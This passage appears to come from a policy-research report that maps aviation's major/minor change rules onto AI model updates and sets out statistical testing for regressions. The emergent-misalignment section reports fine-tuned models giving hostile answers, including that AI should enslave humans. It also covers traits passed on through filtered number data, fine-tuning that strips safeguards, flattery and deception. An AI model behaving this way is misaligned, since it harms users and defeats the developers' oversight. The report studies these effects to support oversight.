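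At Level A or B, new weights would normally make the change major unless the parameter exception covered them, but EASA isn't initially accepting networks at those levels. At Level C, the classification would depend on whether retraining had "deeply changed" the code. Retraining a network from scratch would probably count as a deep change, but it is unclear whether a few extra hours of training would. The software rule does not apply at Level D, where the worst failure effect is minor.

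A retrained Level D network could still be a major change if the company wanted to show compliance by a method that EASA had not previously accepted for that kind of change. Many methods are still unaccepted because the main standard is in draft. This should gradually become a less common reason for classifying retraining as major, because once EASA has accepted a way of checking one retrained version of a network, the company could use it again for the next. Routine retraining might then become minor.

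How much evidence the company can reuse is a separate question. The 2003 order offers useful conditions, though the FAA wrote them for conventional software. The agency accepted old evidence in a new project only if the material was unchanged, the new software level was no higher than the old one, the inputs were equivalent, and the software ran on the same type of computer and did the same job. The FAA would refuse if reuse harmed safety or took the software outside a pre-approved range of data or parameters.

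Under these conditions, a company that retrained a network could keep its requirements, test procedures and records of unchanged training data. It could also keep the approval of the conventional software around the network, as long as the analysis showed that the new outputs did not affect that software. It could not reuse the old test results, because they describe the behaviour of weights that the company has removed.

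The companion standard ARP4754B, which covers the whole system, sorts the system's parts into four categories after a change. *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements software, lists them as unmodified and unaffected, affected, modified, and new. A retrained network would be modified, and a display that shows its output might be affected even if nobody had edited the display's code.

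A similar principle applies to development tools. Zietsman describes the rules in DO-330, the standard for tools that companies rely on in certification. A company need not requalify a tool if the tool, its use and its environment are unchanged. If only the environment has changed, the company must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the company must requalify it to the extent that an impact analysis requires. For a neural network, these tools could include the training software.

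### Recertification triggers for a vision system

Aviation's classification rules apply when a company changes its design, but a network can also become less reliable because the world around it changes. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose recertification triggers that cover both. They tried their approach on Air Sight, an experimental system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. It uses a frozen network, and the researchers treat it as Level D. They would require recertification in four situations:

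- The system's accuracy in operation falls below the required threshold.
- The distribution of the data, or the model's architecture, changes by more than 30 per cent.
- Operating conditions change substantially, for example because of a new type of mission.
- The developers change how the system handles uncertainty, for example by revising the confidence it needs before identifying a vehicle.

Only architectural changes and new rules for uncertainty are always the developers' decisions. Somebody has to notice falling accuracy and shifts in the data while the system is in use. Air Sight's monitoring detected one such shift when the system met vehicles and conditions that its training data had not represented. Sridhar and colleagues would rely on periodic checks for such drift between recertifications.

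The researchers tested the system's robustness by adding random noise to the test images. In this test, 79 per cent of the system's detections were correct, and it found 75 per cent of the vehicles it should have found. Its predictions shifted by less than 30 per cent, so the researchers concluded that it did not need recertification. They give no reason for choosing 30 per cent, and they apply the same figure to the data, the architecture and the predictions, which are quite different things. It is also not obvious how to measure a 30 per cent change in a network's architecture.

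The researchers also combined their assessments of Air Sight into a single weighted score out of 100:

0.30 × 78.2 (development) + 0.35 × 90.0 (verification) + 0.20 × 52.5 (quality assurance) + 0.15 × 61.5 (configuration management) = 74.7

This counts as "moderate assurance" on their scale. Good test results offset low scores for arrangements after certification, such as 55 for monitoring and 58 for managing changes. The researchers acknowledge that Air Sight has no structured process for updates after certification, and attribute this to its being experimental. But their triggers depend on somebody monitoring the system and recording changes.

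Retraining alone is not one of the four triggers. The researchers call it a major update and require version control, with review and possible recertification for significant updates. But if the developers retrained the network on similar data, kept its architecture and met the accuracy threshold, none of the triggers would apply. The new version could still recognise lorries better and ambulances worse, and its average accuracy would not show the difference.

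## Applying the aviation test to fine-tunes, prompt edits and weight swaps

Researchers have suggested applying aviation's major and minor classes to AI models, though in far less detail than the aviation rules. An early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), recommended that developers repeat a lightweight risk assessment before each large update to a deployed model. It also recommended repeating the assessment every few months, even without an update, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model.

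Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) make the comparison with aviation directly in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. In an appendix, they suggest that regulators might allow minor model updates with little or no oversight, while major ones would trigger a full re-evaluation. They focus on downstream developers, companies that modify a model somebody else built. The aviation counterpart is an outside firm that modifies another company's aircraft and needs a supplemental type certificate for a major change. A developer updating its own model is more like the design holder, and under EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* only the design holder may apply for a major change to the original certificate.

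Williams and colleagues also compare criteria for deciding which modifications to regulate. Cost, computing power and the amount of training data are relatively easy to measure. But a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so a dangerous modification could fall below any threshold set on these measures. A developer could also stop training just short of the threshold. A marked improvement in capability is a better guide to risk, but nobody can assess it until after the modification. Aviation's definition has the same weakness, because it depends on how the aircraft differs afterwards.

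The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, analysed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025, and sorted the updates into eight archetypes. Its summary, *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, reports that 61.1 per cent of updates could increase systemic risk through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8 per cent concentrated on safety and security. These figures describe what an update might do, and they exclude anything the companies did not announce.

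The Future Society would require a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms. It would allow a simplified assessment or none for minor performance improvements, and would have regulators encourage safety improvements. Retraining a model's conversational tone fits none of these categories well, although the summary's leading example of what can go wrong was OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. Under aviation's criteria, retraining the tone would be a major change by default.

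*Certified Safe* goes furthest because it proposes an initial approval against which later changes could be compared. Once a model met its certification basis, the regulator would issue a deployment card, which states the conditions of legal use, and instructions for continued safety. One of the five major challenges the proposal identifies is writing a specific and comprehensive list of requirements that a developer could demonstrably meet.

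### The argument in four premises

The case for using aviation's test on model updates depends on four premises:

1. There is an approved baseline, a recorded version of the model that somebody has found to meet known requirements.
2. A finite list covers the characteristics that matter.
3. The developer can know an update's effect on those characteristics before release.
4. Whoever classifies the update does so honestly.

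If all four hold, the developer can compare the update with the baseline, look for an appreciable effect on anything listed, and choose the level of scrutiny accordingly. Knowing the effect in advance depends on the quality of evaluations, and honest classification depends largely on incentives. Both also require a baseline and a list, because developers can only measure or misreport an effect against them.

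### Whether there is an approved baseline

A company that applies to change an aircraft must identify the starting configuration, every area the change affects, and what it needs to investigate again. To do the same for a chatbot, a developer would have to record the weights, system prompt, filters, tools, routing rules and sampling settings.

The baseline may also need to cover stored summaries and memories. *Context Scaling* (2026) points out that these can change a model's behaviour after it has passed a safety evaluation, even if the weights stay fixed. It recommends keeping versions of memories as well as weights, with a separate record of each rollback. A chatbot that remembers its users stores different notes for each one, so no single configuration describes the whole service. The baseline could still include the rules for what the system stores and how it uses those notes.

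*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the model that answers them. It scored nine developers on their public documents and standard API access. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated. Even so, some of Anthropic's figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model in service was the one evaluated. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not link the two sets of names.

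The study could only score what was public, so developers may have much better internal records. Recording an exact version is technically easy. Abraham and Bucknall note that Replicate, which hosts other companies' models, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the files, so the code changes if anyone alters them.

The first premise therefore holds only in part. A developer can record a baseline, but in most cases only the developer has approved it. An update with "no appreciable effect" would then be about as safe as the version before it. That is useful to know, but a dangerous model could remain just as dangerous through any number of minor updates.

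### What could stand in for airworthiness

EASA's guidance interprets airworthiness as conforming to the type design and being in a condition for safe operation. A developer can check whether a model conforms by comparing files, but needs some account of what safety means for a chatbot to judge whether it is safe to operate.

One candidate is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot give serious help with biological weapons because it fails tests of that ability and a filter also blocks the topic. An update would have an appreciable effect if it undermined either part of this argument. Williams and colleagues would let some downstream developers satisfy a regulator by showing that their changes do not materially alter the original safety case.

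This approach catches small changes, since a one-line edit to the filter could remove half the argument. But as with the FAA's 2009 draft definition of "appreciable", the developer must know whether the argument still holds before deciding how thoroughly to check it. A safety case also covers only the dangers its writers considered, so one about biological weapons would not help classify an update that made the model flatter its users.

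Zietsman describes a refinement from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers can verify that its neural network matches a look-up table of the right responses. The table is based on the assumptions that sensors are perfect and that aircraft manoeuvre within certain limits. If those assumptions fail, the assurance lapses even though the network still matches the table. A developer could similarly list the assumptions behind its safety case. If one of them is that the model has no web access, adding a browser would be a major change.

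A published behaviour specification would cover more. Some developers describe how they want their models to behave, including how honest they should be and what they should refuse, so flattery could count as a departure from the specification. However, phrases such as "be helpful" are much harder to test than a load limit on a wing, and the developer can rewrite the specification.

*Silent Revision* (2026) documents such rewriting in related documents, the frameworks in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous models. One developer changed its response to a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and acknowledged this in its changelog. Elsewhere, a criterion for when a model counts as notably more capable disappeared, and the study lists no explanation from the developer. A design holder can't revise its certification basis like this, because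 any change that requires an adjustment to the basis is major under EASA's condition (a). A developer could adopt the same rule and treat an update as major if it needed a new specification.

A list of graded failures would be the closest match to aviation. For example, a developer might grade a clumsy tone as minor, a wrong tax deadline as major, encouragement to stop taking prescribed medicine as hazardous, and effective help with a weapon of mass destruction as catastrophic. Engineers can grade an aircraft's systems separately because the systems do different jobs, and a reading light cannot move the rudder. But a model uses the same weights to produce tax deadlines and medical advice. Aviation sets a software level by the worst failure the software could contribute to, so the whole model would get the highest level.

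### What general-purpose use does to the list

Aviation's list ends with an open-ended phrase, "other characteristics affecting the airworthiness of the product". The list still works because engineers know what the aircraft is for and have a fixed set of requirements, so they can usually tell what the phrase covers.

A general-purpose model has no such limits on its use. The Future Society imagines a healthcare start-up whose mental-health assistant begins to echo patients' wishes after a seemingly routine update to its underlying model. The model's developer may know nothing about that product and so have no reason to list the assistant's clinical caution as a characteristic to protect.

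A longer list would help, but a usable one has to group many behaviours under each heading, and a group's average can hide changes within it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) discusses earlier research on "negative flips", in which a new version of a model does worse at particular tasks despite improving overall. An update could raise a model's average score on legal questions while making its answers about tenancy worse.

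*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) offers an alternative to the list. Before an update, the developer declares which inputs it is meant to affect, and afterwards tests whether answers to any other inputs have changed. The declared inputs are excluded because the update is supposed to change some of those answers. The test looks for changed answers because accuracy alone can hide them. A medical update could change a tenth of a model's legal answers and still pass an accuracy test if the new errors and new corrections cancelled out. The study found that accuracy tests missed this kind of change in medical and legal updates to its two main models, and in ten fine-tuned models that others had published.

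Like aviation's basic definition, the study counts improvements as changes, so a beneficial change outside the declared area is still leakage. A developer could therefore use the method to classify updates, treating any substantial leakage as major. But the method shows where an update changed the model's behavior, not whether the changes are good or bad, and it can detect changes only on the kinds of questions in the test set. The main test used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, with further checks on free-form questions, unsafe requests and open-ended chat.

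The second premise is therefore false for a general-purpose model as a whole. It is more plausible for a model with a restricted use, such as answering questions about one company's products. For other models, the developer can use the declared area to judge unintended changes, but still needs a list of harms to judge intended ones.

### Why a fine-tune does not fall under the parameter exception

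A fine-tune may seem to fall under EASA's exception for parameters that vary within a verified range, because the network's structure stays the same and each weight may move only slightly.

But nobody has verified a range for the weights. Evaluations test one set of weights, and the results may not hold for similar sets. In the yaw damper example, the company verified a single gain from 0.8 to 1.2, which is 41 settings in steps of 0.01. Two interacting numbers with 41 settings each would have 41 × 41 = 1,681 combinations, and 100 would have about 10¹⁶¹. Developers can't test every combination even for a tiny network, and fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights at once.

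It is possible to verify a range mathematically, at least for small networks. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region T around the current weights in which every possible set of weights θ′ satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here x is an input and y its correct answer. The function φ is a penalty, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, E takes the average over inputs, and δ is the highest average penalty allowed. The method has four steps:

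1. Give each weight an interval around its current value.
2. Calculate a limit on how badly the network could perform with any combination of weights from those intervals.
3. Widen the intervals as far as possible while this worst case stays within δ.
4. If later training moves a weight outside its interval, move it back to the nearest end.

If a weight's interval runs from 0.42 to 0.47 and a training update would set it to 0.51, the software stores 0.47. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the developer uses.

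The researchers also account for testing only a sample of inputs. When the penalty is between 0 and 1, they subtract √(ln(1/β) / 2N) from the limit, where N is the number of test examples and β is the chance of being wrong. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.05, they subtract about 0.012. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the worst case calculated on the sample must therefore be no higher than about 8.8 per cent.

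Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied this method to a small network that reads handwritten digits and to the last layer of a larger image classifier. They also used language models from several companies, kept frozen throughout, to turn online comments into lists of numbers, and trained a single layer on top to recognise hate speech. After certifying intervals for that layer, they fine-tuned it on five other collections of comments. The layer learned the new tasks, sometimes with some loss of accuracy, and the method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task.

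Extending this to all the weights of a frontier model would be difficult, because the calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic as networks get deeper and wider, until the early layers have almost no room to change. The guarantee also covers only the property the researchers specified. For example, a fine-tune confined to certified intervals for legal accuracy could still make a model flatter users more.

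An ordinary fine-tune therefore doesn't qualify for the exception, but some settings of a deployed model could. One is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable words. A developer can evaluate a model at several temperatures and later choose another within the tested range. The developer should also test combinations of settings, since a temperature that works well with long reasoning may work badly with short reasoning.

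### Provisional classes for common updates

Applied strictly, EASA's seven conditions would classify almost every model update as major, so they would not be useful for sorting updates. Answering questions is a function that can fail catastrophically, so condition (g), on hazardous or catastrophic failures, would cover any change to the answers. There are also few agreed methods for showing that a model is safe, so condition (c), on methods the regulator has not accepted, would cover any update that needed evidence of safety.

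The table below therefore uses a narrower reading. It assumes that the developer has a recorded baseline, a list of requirements and an accepted set of evaluations. It applies condition (g) only where an update directly concerns severe harms, and it treats the model as Level B software. It treats weights as part of the executable code, although EASA's rule does not mention them. Conditions (d), (e) and (f) concern considerable new evidence, altered limits and mandatory safety fixes. The table omits conditions (a) and (b), on changed or reinterpreted requirements, because they depend on the particular update. Either could make any of these updates major.

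| Update | Relevant conditions | Software rule | Provisional class and deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | (d) | New weights, no verified range | Major: software rule |
| Weight swap to a different model | (d), possibly (c) | New weights, no verified range | Major: (d) and software rule |
| Rollback of the whole system | None, unless mandatory (f) | Same software as before | Minor: existing evidence applies |
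| Rollback of the weights alone | (d) | Old weights in new surroundings | Major until tested together: (d) |
| Storing weights in fewer bits | (d) | Altered weights | Major: software rule |
| Correcting a spelling in the system prompt | None expected | Not executable code | Minor: intent unchanged |
| New behavioural instruction in the system prompt | (d), sometimes (e) or (g) | Not executable code | Major unless existing evidence covers it: (d) |
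| Loosening a safety filter | (e), (g) | Applies if the filter's code or weights change | Major: (g) |
| Adding a web browser | (d), possibly (g) | New function and new outside connection | Major: new connection |
| Routing to an equivalent installation | None, if equivalence is established | Same model, tested hardware | Minor: existing evidence applies |
| Routing to a different model | (d) | Different weights answer the user | Major: (d) |
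| Lower default reasoning effort | (d), if untested | Exception applies within a tested range | Minor if tested: parameter exception |
| Safety fix ordered by a regulator | (f) | Depends on the fix | Major: (f), unless the regulator agrees otherwise |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Storing weights in fewer bits involves no new training, and a developer might do it the same way for every model. Once a regulator has accepted a method of checking the result and the developer has shown that the compressed version behaves equivalently to the original, there would be a good case for classing later conversions as minor.

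The classification in the reasoning-effort row depends heavily on which characteristics are listed. Anthropic's reduction in Claude Code's default effort would qualify for the parameter exception if the company had already verified the lower setting. But that exception applies only to the software rule, and to be minor, a change must also have no appreciable effect on the listed characteristics. A noticeable decline in the quality of programming work would make the change major if the list included that quality, but the change would be minor, despite users' complaints, if the list covered only severe harms.

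Tightening a safety filter is also hard to classify as major or minor. In aviation, making the list of equipment allowed to be out of order stricter is generally a minor change. A stricter filter on questions about drug overdoses might block some dangerous requests, but it might also stop a nurse from checking a safe dose. Whether that counts as a harm again depends on which harms are listed.

Aviation's rule for mandatory fixes conflicts with The Future Society's wish to encourage safety updates, because a developer facing an urgent problem might delay a fix that had to go through the full process for a major change. EASA's leeway to treat simple mandatory fixes as minor would transfer fairly well to model updates.

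With so many updates in the major class, a full re-evaluation each time would be expensive. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger with different consequences, in place of a single test of whether a change is "material":

- The developer fully re-evaluates the model if its capabilities or refusals shift beyond a threshold, or if it gains a dangerous capability.
- The developer updates its documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift beyond a threshold.
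- The developer logs and discloses any change to components such as the system prompt, filters, routing or tools.

Under this scheme, a spelling correction would need only a log entry unless tests showed a larger effect. The scheme relies on tests for capability and drift, and its numerical thresholds are only illustrative. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers may optimise for the fixed prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly could reduce that problem but would make it harder to compare results over time.

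### Borrowing the tool rules for system prompts

EASA's software rule gives little guidance on system prompts because a prompt is not executable code. Zietsman proposes to borrow instead from DO-330, the standard for certification tools. Its three cases would apply to a prompt roughly as follows:

- If the prompt, the model and the use are all unchanged, the earlier evaluation still counts.
- If the prompt is unchanged but its surroundings are different, for example because the developer has retrained the model, the developer must show that the new surroundings are equivalent.
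- If the developer has edited the prompt, it must evaluate the prompt again to the extent that an impact analysis requires.

Under DO-330, a tool's earlier approval lapses after a change unless the company shows that the approval still applies. The size of the change does not matter if the change affects how the tool's output supports the certification. Applied to prompts, this rule would prevent a developer from treating an edit as harmless just because it was short.

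An unchanged prompt in new surroundings is an especially useful case because developers can easily overlook it. The healthcare start-up in The Future Society's scenario could leave its instructions untouched and still get different behaviour after the model's developer retrained the weights. Under Zietsman's approach, the start-up would have to check that its prompt still worked, which it could do only if it knew about the update.

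There are also good reasons to be cautious about the comparison, which Zietsman calls a structural analogy, "not a regulatory transplant". DO-330 covers tools that engineers use to develop or check software, whereas a system prompt is part of the product in service and can influence every answer. EASA's guidance on flight manuals, which treats spelling corrections as minor, may be a closer match. But a model may react to differences in spelling or wording that a pilot would ignore. An impact analysis is also hard, because engineers cannot trace which of a model's answers depend on a particular sentence in the prompt.

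Zietsman also has an interest in the proposal, having created PromptQ, a framework that scores prompts and similar documents on seven principles. One principle is that a document should state when it needs checking again. Five AI raters scored 34 such documents, and none of the documents included this statement. Zietsman acknowledges that it is circular to use PromptQ to demonstrate a gap that PromptQ is meant to fill, and has no data linking low scores to actual failures. Zietsman also concedes that a model may not follow a prompt even if it is complete and well organised.

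DO-330's burden of proof does not depend on PromptQ, so a developer could adopt it without scoring any documents. Instead of an impact analysis, the developer could run a standard set of evaluations after every edit, as Anthropic has committed to doing for Claude Code's system prompt.

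## Whether an update's effect can be known before release

Aviation companies classify updates to conventional software by tracing connections through design documents, but a developer can't do this for a frontier model. It can either judge an update from the edit itself, assuming that a small edit has a small effect, or run tests and wait for the results. Judging from the edit takes far less effort, and a light process for minor updates would mostly depend on it.

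### Small edits with wide effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one narrow task badly had changed its behaviour in unrelated conversations, an effect they call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security holes. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the work, which appeared in *Nature* that January. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning answers hostile or harmful to people, to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. One answer suggested that AI should enslave humans. The 20 per cent figure applies only to the questions the researchers chose, so it does not measure how often everyday conversations would go wrong.

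Reading the training data may not reveal the danger either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although a reviewer would have seen only numbers in its training data.

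Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested the effect more systematically. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on each of 13 datasets chosen to cause it. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, on prompts outside the training topic. For each behaviour they calculated

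Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the share of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the share afterwards. Dividing by 1 − r expresses the change as a fraction of the room the model had to get worse. If deceptive answers rose from 60 to 80 per cent, Δ would be 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size did not explain the difference. Llama with 70 billion weights shifted more than Gemma with 4 billion, but Qwen3 with 32 billion shifted less than Qwen3 with 8 billion. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since the model also got worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen3.8 may have scored low because the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of its unusual architecture.

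For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings. These control models hardly shifted. The two edits in each pair were about the same size by any measure a developer could take beforehand, such as the number of prompts or trained weights, but only one made the model behave badly. A rule that classified edits by size would have put both in the same class.

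The exact figures warrant caution. On eight questions from the original study, the insecure-code dataset produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across these models, although the longer test showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used other models to judge the answers. They also cite research showing that the measured rate depends on the response format, the choice of judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned.

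Developers don't usually train models on deliberately bad advice, so the control models may be a better guide to an ordinary update. But Domingues and colleagues list other studies in which training on harmless-looking data, or learning to cheat on harmless tasks, produced the effect. They also note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

Some of the effect may still be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning and used it to predict, to some extent, how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. To use this method, a developer would need to study how its model processes particular prompts, which is closer to an impact analysis than to measuring the edit.

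### When the same training gives different results

A developer might instead rely on precedent, expecting a retraining to go well because the last one with the same procedure did. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, tested how often this expectation fails. They define a recipe as everything that determines the result of training except chance, including the starting model, the data and the settings. They ran 36 recipes 59 times each, for a total of 2,124 runs, and changed only the random seed between runs of the same recipe. The seed affects, among other things, which examples a run draws from a fixed pool and in what order.

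Each run trained a detector to recognise made-up answers. The researchers counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and made-up answers, fell below 0.70. Guessing would score 0.50. The 59 runs of one recipe had a mean score of 0.884, but almost none scored close to it. Most scored about 0.97, and 12 failed, several of them with scores near 0.50.

Of the 27 recipes whose mean passed the threshold, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. Reliability on one dataset also didn't carry over to another. One recipe never failed in 59 runs, but failed in 20 of 29 when the researchers retrained the model on dialogues instead of questions and answers.

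These were fairly small models doing a narrow task, and a developer would easily notice if a chatbot had collapsed to the level of guessing. Subtler differences between runs are harder to notice and hard to predict from the average of earlier runs, so a developer needs to test each new set of weights.

### What compression changes

Even compression, which should be the easiest kind of update to predict because the developer intends no change in behaviour, can change a model's answers. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Flip*, compressed a model that answers questions about images by storing its weights in 4 bits. This changed 265 of its 9,000 answers, about 3 per cent, but barely changed its accuracy.

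According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Dutta and colleagues introduced the term "flips" for answers that change while accuracy stays the same. New errors and new corrections cancel out in the average, but the corrections don't help users who depended on the answers that are now wrong.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier research in which 4-bit compression lowered a model's confidence in the correct answer, especially on questions where the uncompressed model was already unsure. A developer could therefore concentrate its checks on those questions.

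It is also possible to estimate how many decisions will change, provided the developer measures the model's outputs rather than the edit. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, used a quantity called total variation:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|.

Here p and q are the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to each possible next word, and Σ adds up the differences. If compression moves "yes" from 0.52 to 0.49 and "no" from 0.48 to 0.51, the total variation is ½ × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03, and "no" becomes the more probable word. Almeida Felicio averaged total variation over many positions in a text, for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most probable word changed was typically about 1.05 times that average. An average of 0.03 would therefore mean that the most probable word changes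 at roughly 3 per cent of positions, but it would not show whether the new words are worse.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that counting changed answers can at least put an upper limit on the possible harm. If two versions give the same answer to 99 per cent of questions, their error rates can't differ by more than 1 percentage point, whatever the correct answers are. A developer can measure this agreement by running both versions on unlabelled questions, so nobody has to mark the answers. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56 per cent of the audits of harmless updates in the paper's main experiments needed no marking.

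When the versions disagree more often than the tolerance allows, someone has to grade a sample of the disagreements, because their number is a poor guide to harm. In Balachandran's experiments on small classifiers, retraining with 30 per cent of the labels corrupted typically changed only 1.5 per cent of predictions but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while some refits in the harmless group changed as many as 5 per cent of predictions. Shrinking a model by rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits typically did not lower accuracy, but a method that simplified the structure of the weights lowered it by 14 points.

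This approach would support classing some compression as a minor change, as long as the model's task has short answers that are right or wrong. Balachandran's guarantee does not cover open-ended chat. Two versions of a chatbot will also word most answers differently, so a count of differences would be a very poor measure of harm.

### Setting a margin and testing against it

To test an update properly, a developer first has to decide how much worse than the current model it is allowed to be. This margin would put a number on "no appreciable effect," as the 0.10 dB limit does for aircraft noise. A non-inferiority test then starts from the assumption that the update is worse than the margin allows, and the developer releases the update only if the results are good enough to reject that assumption.

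Many release decisions follow a weaker rule, under which an update passes unless the tests detect harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare the two. Let D be the measured change in a score, with negative values meaning that the new version is worse. Let ε be the margin, s the standard error (the typical size of random error in D), and z a number that sets the level of confidence, 1.645 for a one-sided 5 per cent test. The update passes

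- the weaker rule if D + zs ≥ −ε
- the non-inferiority test if D − zs ≥ −ε.

In the example, the update lowers the true score by 0.20, four times the margin of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. This update passes the weaker rule about 56 per cent of the time and the non-inferiority test less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Noisy tests make the weaker rule easier to pass, so a developer that tests less is more likely to get approval under it.

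The gap widened when the researchers simulated an update that had to pass on 32 groups of 512 questions each. Performance on one group declined by 0.022, slightly more than the allowed margin of 0.020. The weaker rule released the update in 99.7 per cent of trials, while the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6 per cent. The violation was too small to make these releases disastrous, but the weaker rule still failed to enforce the margin in nearly every trial.

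The non-inferiority test has the same default as aviation's definition of a minor change, which treats a change as major until someone shows otherwise. It also needs a lot of data. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their procedure on real models that read handwritten digits, it kept the old version every time because there was too little data for the new one to pass. A developer can't solve this by testing many candidate versions on the same questions and choosing one that passes. In a simulation with 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed, this approach released a harmful version in 97.5 per cent of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced the figure to 3.0 per cent.

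*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) shows how close the results of such tests can be. It used 542 programming tasks and a margin of 3 percentage points, or about 16 tasks, to decide whether compressed models were good enough. A 4-bit model with 3 billion weights passed easily. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.051.

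### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 per cent of relevant conversations, and an update doubles this to 2 per cent. The developer wants a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time and detects the doubling 80 per cent of the time. The standard formula for the number of prompts per version is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

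The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5 per cent and 80 per cent requirements, and p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates. Filling them in gives

n = 6.18 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 1,800.

The developer therefore needs about 1,800 medical-advice prompts for each version, and will still miss one such doubling in five. Larger changes are much easier to detect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a slightly different formula for a similar case and calculates that about 185 items are enough to detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent.

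A non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 percentage point needs about 1,200 prompts per version if both versions' true failure rate is 1 per cent. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin of 0.1 percentage points would need a hundred times as many prompts, about 120,000 per version. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) warns more generally that tighter margins need substantially larger samples.

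The prompts must also be independent. If the developer writes 180 questions and rewords each one ten times, the 1,800 prompts contain much less information than 1,800 separate questions, because a model that fails on one wording will often fail on the others. Giving both versions of the model the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because the difference between their scores is less noisy if they tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts.

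For severe harms, the developer would hope to see no failures in testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n answers without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean test at 95 per cent confidence. The table applies this to a service with 500 million weekly users, each exposed to the risk once a week.

| Prompts without a failure | Highest plausible rate | People affected each week at that rate |
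|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 |

A failure with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would thus reach 5,000 people a week. A test of 3,000 prompts would miss it 97 per cent of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives this difference in scale as a reason evaluations miss failures, even when the test prompts closely resemble what users later ask. It proposes measuring how likely each test prompt is to produce the failure, even when the probability is very low, and using these probabilities to forecast how bad the worst prompts will be among a much larger number of users.

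Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate such rates by making the failure more common and then calculating backwards. Their method is for failures that fine-tuning was meant to suppress. It has three steps:

1. Compare the next-word probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models, and exaggerate the difference in the direction of the original. This reverses the fine-tuning and goes further, so failures become frequent.
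2. Choose a strength at which failures are common but the model does not fail nearly every time.
3. Label about 1,000 answers at that strength, and use the probabilities of the failing answers to estimate how quickly failures become rarer as the exaggeration is removed.

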